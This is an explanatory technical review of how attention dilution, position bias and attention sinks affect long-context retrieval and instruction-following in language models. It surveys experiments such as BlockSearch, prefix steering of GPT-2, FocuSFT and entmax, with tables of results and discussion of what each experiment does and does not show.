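*Lost in the Middle* (Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that models answered well when the relevant passage was near the beginning or end of the context and badly when it was in the middle, so accuracy plotted against position forms a U-shaped curve. Dilution alone predicts a flat line, because moving a passage doesn't change how many tokens compete with it when the model answers. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) adds that in large models reading natural text, the recent end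 is usually stronger than the beginning.

Context windows have since grown to a million tokens, and strong models score nearly perfectly on the simplest test, which is to find one sentence planted in unrelated text. That test overstates what they can do with a full window. MSA-4B, an open model built for very long contexts, scores almost perfectly on it but found the right document only 16% of the time in a more realistic search through about a million tokens. Developers also publish little about what happens inside such models. Kimi K3 has an advertised window of a million tokens, but according to Rizwan and colleagues its technical report contains benchmark scores and no measurements of attention. Of its 93 layers, 69 use linear attention, so a storage limit could also cause neglect in this model.

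### Searching a million tokens of documents

To test dilution, an experiment has to vary the number of competitors while keeping the answer in the same place. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, came close to this with BlockSearch, a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained to work as a search engine. Its prompt contains a collection of short documents, each with a random four-digit code, followed by a query. The model must output the code of the document that best answers the query. They trained it on collections of 256 documents and tested it on collections of 500 to 10,000.

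The tokens of each document attend only to one another, and position numbers restart with every document. All documents therefore have the same apparent distance from the query. Shuffling them along with their position codes would not change the computation, so no document can be neglected because it is in the middle.

The table shows how often three systems found the right passage in collections from MS MARCO, a set of web passages and search queries. The largest collection has about 950,000 tokens. The conventional retriever uses the same base model and training data as BlockSearch, but it turns each document into a single vector and returns the document whose vector is most similar to the query's.

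| Documents | BlockSearch | Conventional retriever | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 95.5% | 95.0% |
| 1,000 | 75.2% | 75.2% | 72.8% |
| 2,500 | 43.8% | 52.8% | 52.0% |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 38.5% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 20.2% | 16.2% |

Dilution across documents can't affect the conventional retriever, because a document's similarity to the query doesn't depend on the number of other documents. Its decline therefore shows that the task itself gets harder. For each of 400 queries, the full collection contains the right document and 24 decoys chosen for their similarity to the query. The smaller collections keep all 400 right documents and a random selection of the rest. The average number of a query's own decoys therefore rises from 0.25 among 500 documents to about 5 among 2,500 and 24 among 10,000, an almost 100-fold increase while the collection grows 20-fold.

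Gollapudi and colleagues cite Google's commercial model Gemini 3 Flash as evidence that the collapse isn't specific to BlockSearch. But Gemini's accuracy is never more than four points below the conventional retriever's, so the harder competition could account for nearly all of its decline. The evidence for dilution is the gap between BlockSearch and the conventional retriever. This gap is clearest on HotpotQA, a collection of encyclopaedia passages, where the retriever's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 79.5% and BlockSearch's fell from 97.0% to 0.5%.

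### Where the attention went

Gollapudi and colleagues measured attention in BlockSearch at layer 19 of 28, where the model determines the first digit of its answer. The correct document supplied 91% of the layer's attention output, measured by vector length, with 500 documents but only 1% with 10,000. The total output shrank by only 36%, because content from the wrong documents replaced content from the correct one.

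These changes are concentrated in a few heads. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) attributed long-context retrieval to a small subset of attention heads, called retrieval heads. In layer 19 of BlockSearch, six of the 16 heads responded to the right document. Another six gave it the same share of attention as any other document, regardless of the collection's size. Averaging over all the heads would have hidden most of the decline.

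In the six retrieval heads, the right document's share of attention fell from 0.82 to 0.0018. The ratio of its attention to that of all the other documents combined fell by a factor of about 2,800. The collection grew 20-fold, which accounts for a factor of 20 and by itself would have lowered the share to about 0.20. The remaining factor of 140 arose because the right document's attention score fell relative to the scores of the others.

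This loss must have come from a change in the query vector. Documents don't attend to one another, so adding more leaves the right document's keys unchanged, apart from small effects of its new code. But by layer 19, the position that produces the query has already read the whole collection in earlier layers. If those layers returned a blurred mixture of documents, the query would match the right one less well. Consistent with this, layer 19's outputs for different queries became much more alike, with their median cosine similarity rising from 0.47 to 0.90. Dilution may therefore build up from layer to layer, which the formula for a single head leaves out. Decoys that misled the early layers could have the same effect.

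Some heads still found the right document when the model as a whole did not. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in layer 19 ranked it first for 33% of queries, while the model gave the right code for 18.8%. This is a generous measure, since it counts a success if any of 16 heads is right and the model has no way of knowing which one. With 10,000 documents the figure was 8%. (A row in the paper's main results table puts the same measure near 100% at every size, which contradicts this analysis.)

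### Repairing the attention

Accuracy fell along with attention to the right document, but both would also fall if large collections harmed the model in some other way. A repair is stronger evidence because it changes how the model distributes attention while the documents and the query stay the same. If accuracy then recovers, the original distribution was probably part of the problem.

Gollapudi and colleagues tried three repairs. One adds a learned constant to the softmax denominator during training, so that a head can assign some of its weight to nothing. Another multiplies the attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents. The third, a form of sparse attention, ranks the documents by their attention scores in layer 16 and lets later layers attend only to the top 256. The table shows accuracy on the largest collections, including one from Natural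 Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google.

| Version | MS MARCO (10,000) | HotpotQA (10,000) | Natural Questions (8,607) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlockSearch | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Added constant | 2.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Length scaling | 16.5% | 56.8% | 30.3% |
| Shortlist of 256 | 18.8% | 78.5% | 34.6% |
| Length scaling and shortlist | 20.5% | 72.5% | 34.3% |
| Conventional retriever | 20.2% | 79.5% | 39.6% |

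(The paper's text gives slightly different figures for some of these, such as 17.8% for length scaling on MS MARCO.)

The shortlist is the most informative repair because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. The right document was on the shortlist for 96% of MS MARCO queries and among the top 32 for 84%. BlockSearch could therefore narrow 10,000 documents to a small group that usually contained the right one, even though it almost never gave the right code. The information was still available in layer 16, but the later layers did not select it.

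The shortlist removes low-scoring documents, so most of the close decoys probably remain. If so, the large number of low-scoring documents caused much of the loss in accuracy, as dilution predicts. Accuracy with the shortlist is close to the conventional retriever's, and the remaining errors probably come from the decoys.

The shortlist has 256 documents, the same number as every collection in training, which weakens this conclusion. Returning the later layers to a familiar number of documents would also help if unfamiliar collection sizes had disrupted them in some way other than dilution. Length scaling avoids this problem because it keeps every document available to those layers, but it required training a new model.

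At least part of the original collapse was unrelated to attention. One version of BlockSearch numbered documents in order and lacked one of the training objectives. Its training had not included high document numbers, and its accuracy was close to zero with 5,000 documents. Replacing the ordered numbers with random codes raised accuracy to 15.0%, and also adding the missing objective raised it to 18.8%.

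The repairs also don't make retrieval reliable. On LIMIT, a test with short biographies and questions such as "Who likes Joshua Trees?", the model with the combined repair found a right answer among 10,000 biographies 13.5% of the time, compared with 2.9% for the conventional retriever and 0.1% for the unrepaired model. Even with 46 biographies, far fewer documents than in training, the repaired model was right only 50.1% of the time, so dilution can't be its main difficulty on that test.

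### Instructions at the start of a long text

As a text grows, an instruction at its start gets further away and competes with more tokens, so dilution and position bias both predict that the model will attend to it less. Kenneth Li and colleagues reported in 2024 that chat models drift from their system prompt, the developer's opening instructions, over a long conversation. In *LaPA²*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler case in which a short prefix such as "Very positive:" sets the tone of everything the model writes.

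For all three tested methods of steering GPT-2 Medium with a prefix, the prefix's share of attention fell roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the text. With the strongest method, the first half of 512-token texts had the requested sentiment 92% of the time, and the second half had it 75% of the time. For 256-token texts, the figures were 94% and 92%.

As a repair, Yang and colleagues raised the prefix's attention scores, without any training, by an amount that grew with the logarithm of the text's length. With the strongest method, the share of texts with the right sentiment rose from 89.1% to 94.3% at 512 tokens and from 96.1% to 97.7% at 64 tokens. The larger gain in long texts could be a reversal of dilution, but long texts also had more errors to correct. The repair removed 48% of the errors in long texts and 41% in short ones, which is not a large difference.

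More attention would also strengthen an instruction that had never been diluted. Texts of every length received the boost, so the comparisons don't show whether it worked by reversing dilution. The repair also raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable the wording is under another language model, from 21.7 to 33.7 in the 512-token texts. This may be because a model that attends more to its instructions attends too little to the sentence it is writing.

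### Weight on the first token

Trained transformers often put a large share of their attention on the first token, called an attention sink, which may be only a marker for the beginning of the text. Qiu and colleagues, as summarised by Rizwan and colleagues, measured that share at an average of 46.7% across the layers of a 15-billion-parameter model, and 83% in one layer. Rizwan and colleagues describe this as attention that the user's text doesn't receive, but that is a loss only if the attention head would otherwise have attended to something useful in the text.

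The attention weights of a head must sum to 1 even when nothing in the text matches its query. If the value vector at the first token is close to zero, the head can attend there and add almost nothing to the residual stream. A first token used this way, called an attention sink, can take half of the head's weight when nothing matches and still leave most of it for a relevant token. Suppose the first token has a score of 7 and 1,000 other tokens have a score of 0. The first token gets 52% of the weight. If a relevant token with a score of 10 then appears, that token gets 91%, compared with 96% if the first token's score had also been 0.

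*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) found that a model's predictions deteriorate sharply without the first tokens in the cache, and that keeping four of them restores its performance. This supports the idea that these tokens serve a purpose. Other researchers think that models also use these positions to store information for later layers, in which case attending to them isn't always a way of doing nothing.

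Rizwan and colleagues tested what causes the sink by training small models with the same architecture on two objectives. Models trained to predict a token at every position put 31.6% of their attention on the first token, compared with 4.9% for models trained to predict only the final answer. Accuracy was almost the same, at 32.0% and 33.3%, so the large sink didn't noticeably reduce retrieval. But a model could score 25% by returning any value from the text, and the sink under the first objective ranged from 8.9% to 45.5% across three runs. The result is consistent with the idea that sinks form where heads have nothing useful to do, but it isn't strong evidence for it.

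Qiu and colleagues removed most of the attention sink by adding a gate that lets each head reduce its own output. Attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the score on RULER, a set of long-context tests, rose from 31.7 to 58.8 at 128,000 tokens. Freed attention may not explain the gain, because the gate also lets a head discard a poor result after computing it.

### Training a model to attend to its context

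Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUSFT*, argue that attention sinks harm training itself, because a model that hardly attends to the relevant text learns little about how to use it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 conversations of at most 4,096 tokens each, in which an AI assistant used tools.

FocuSFT adds an inner loop to every training step. The loop adjusts a small set of temporary parameters to predict the assistant's replies in the current conversation. FocuSFT then updates the main model with these parameters in place and discards them afterward. During training, tokens in the prompts and tool results can also attend to later tokens, so the first token is no longer the only one that every other token can attend to.

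With ordinary fine-tuning, 13.5% of the attention from the assistant's replies went to the prompts and tool results, and 30.1% went to the first five tokens, the attention sink. With FocuSFT, the shares were 41.4% and 0.06%. The increase for the prompts and tool results was 27.9 percentage points, close to the 30-point decrease for the sink.

FocuSFT also improved task performance. On RULER's word-counting task, which requires gathering information from the whole text, accuracy at 16,000 tokens rose from 72.9% to 81.1%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that the model answered with tools, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 19.4%. The table shows accuracy on the long-text test BABILong, with each part of the method added separately.

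| Training | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.2% | 62.6% | 47.4% | 33.2% |
| Two-way attention only | 65.4% | 57.6% | 46.0% | 33.0% |
| Inner loop only | 82.4% | 72.6% | 56.6% | 39.0% |
| Both (FocuSFT) | 84.4% | 72.8% | 57.6% | 42.8% |

The results don't show that the extra attention caused the improvement. Pei and colleagues credit two-way attention with removing the sink, but two-way attention alone made the model worse. Most of the gain came from the inner loop, and they report no attention measurements for the versions with only one of the two changes. The 41.4% figure also comes from a single conversation and is averaged over all heads and layers, so it could differ from the attention in the few heads that retrieve information.

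Between 4K and 32K tokens, accuracy fell by 37.0 points with ordinary fine-tuning and by 41.6 points with FocuSFT. If FocuSFT had mainly repaired dilution, its drop should have been the smaller one. The largest gains were on questions that required combining several facts or tracking their order in time. On questions about a single fact, FocuSFT lowered accuracy at 16K tokens from 57% to 52%. The method may have taught the model to combine facts better at any text length.

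### Scaling and exact zeros

Vasylenko and colleagues trained language models with 420 million parameters from scratch, using either softmax attention or entmax attention, which can assign a weight of exactly zero. Some of the models also scaled the attention scores by length. The training texts had up to 2,048 tokens, and the researchers then tested whether the models could find a passkey planted in longer texts.

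| Attention | 2K tokens | 4K | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.4% | 94.2% | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| Softmax with length scaling | 99.8% | 99.2% | 92.0% | 75.2% |
| Entmax | 99.8% | 89.0% | 21.6% | 1.2% |
| Entmax with learned scaling | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 97.4% |

Exact zeros made little difference without scaling. With scaling, entmax did better than softmax, but its scaling was also more flexible because each head could adjust it to the current token. So the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the zeros. On a harder version of the task, the best model found only 25.4% of the passkeys at 8K tokens.

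Restricting attention to fewer tokens can also reduce accuracy. On a recall task with training sequences of 64 tokens, models that could attend only to the 32 highest-scoring tokens had 100% accuracy at that length but 6.2% on sequences four times as long. Ordinary softmax stayed at 100%. The best form of attention also depends on the task. On a copying task with sequences 64 times as long as those in training, softmax with length scaling reached 95.8%, compared with 86.6% for entmax with learned scaling and 0% for plain entmax.

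All four kinds of attention in the passkey test were nearly perfect at the training length, so dilution wasn't a practical limit there. Softmax attention's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 11.4% when the text doubled from 4K to 8K tokens. Doubling the number of competing tokens only halves the relevant token's odds in one head, which seems too little to explain such a steep drop. The effect may have built up over several layers, as in BlockSearch.

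### Attention weight and influence

A head's effect on the answer depends on the value vectors as well as the attention weights. The right document out of 5,000 received 1.8% of the attention in BlockSearch's retrieval heads but supplied 6% of the layer's output. More attention also doesn't always make an answer more likely, because a head can lower the score of the word it attends to, as in Ortu's experiments on false statements.

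Information can also reach the answer indirectly, through later tokens that attended to its source. A model can then use the penicillin allergy without attending to the original line when it answers. BlockSearch blocks most of these indirect routes because tokens in one document can't attend to tokens in another, so its attention weights are easier to interpret than those of an ordinary model.

In BlockSearch, attention weights predicted accuracy when they were small. With 5,000 documents, the unrepaired model gave the right document 1.8% of the attention and was correct 18.8% of the time. With 10,000, the version with length scaling gave it 1.9% and was correct 16.5% of the time. When the weights were already large, increasing them did not improve accuracy. With 1,000 documents, length scaling raised the right document's share from 48% to 63%, while accuracy went from 75.2% to 74.5%.

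The experiments with GPT-2 showed more clearly that accuracy need not fall when attention does. With the simplest method of steering the topic, the prefix's share of attention kept falling as the text grew, but accuracy was 70.8% in texts of 64 tokens and 70.3% in texts of 512.
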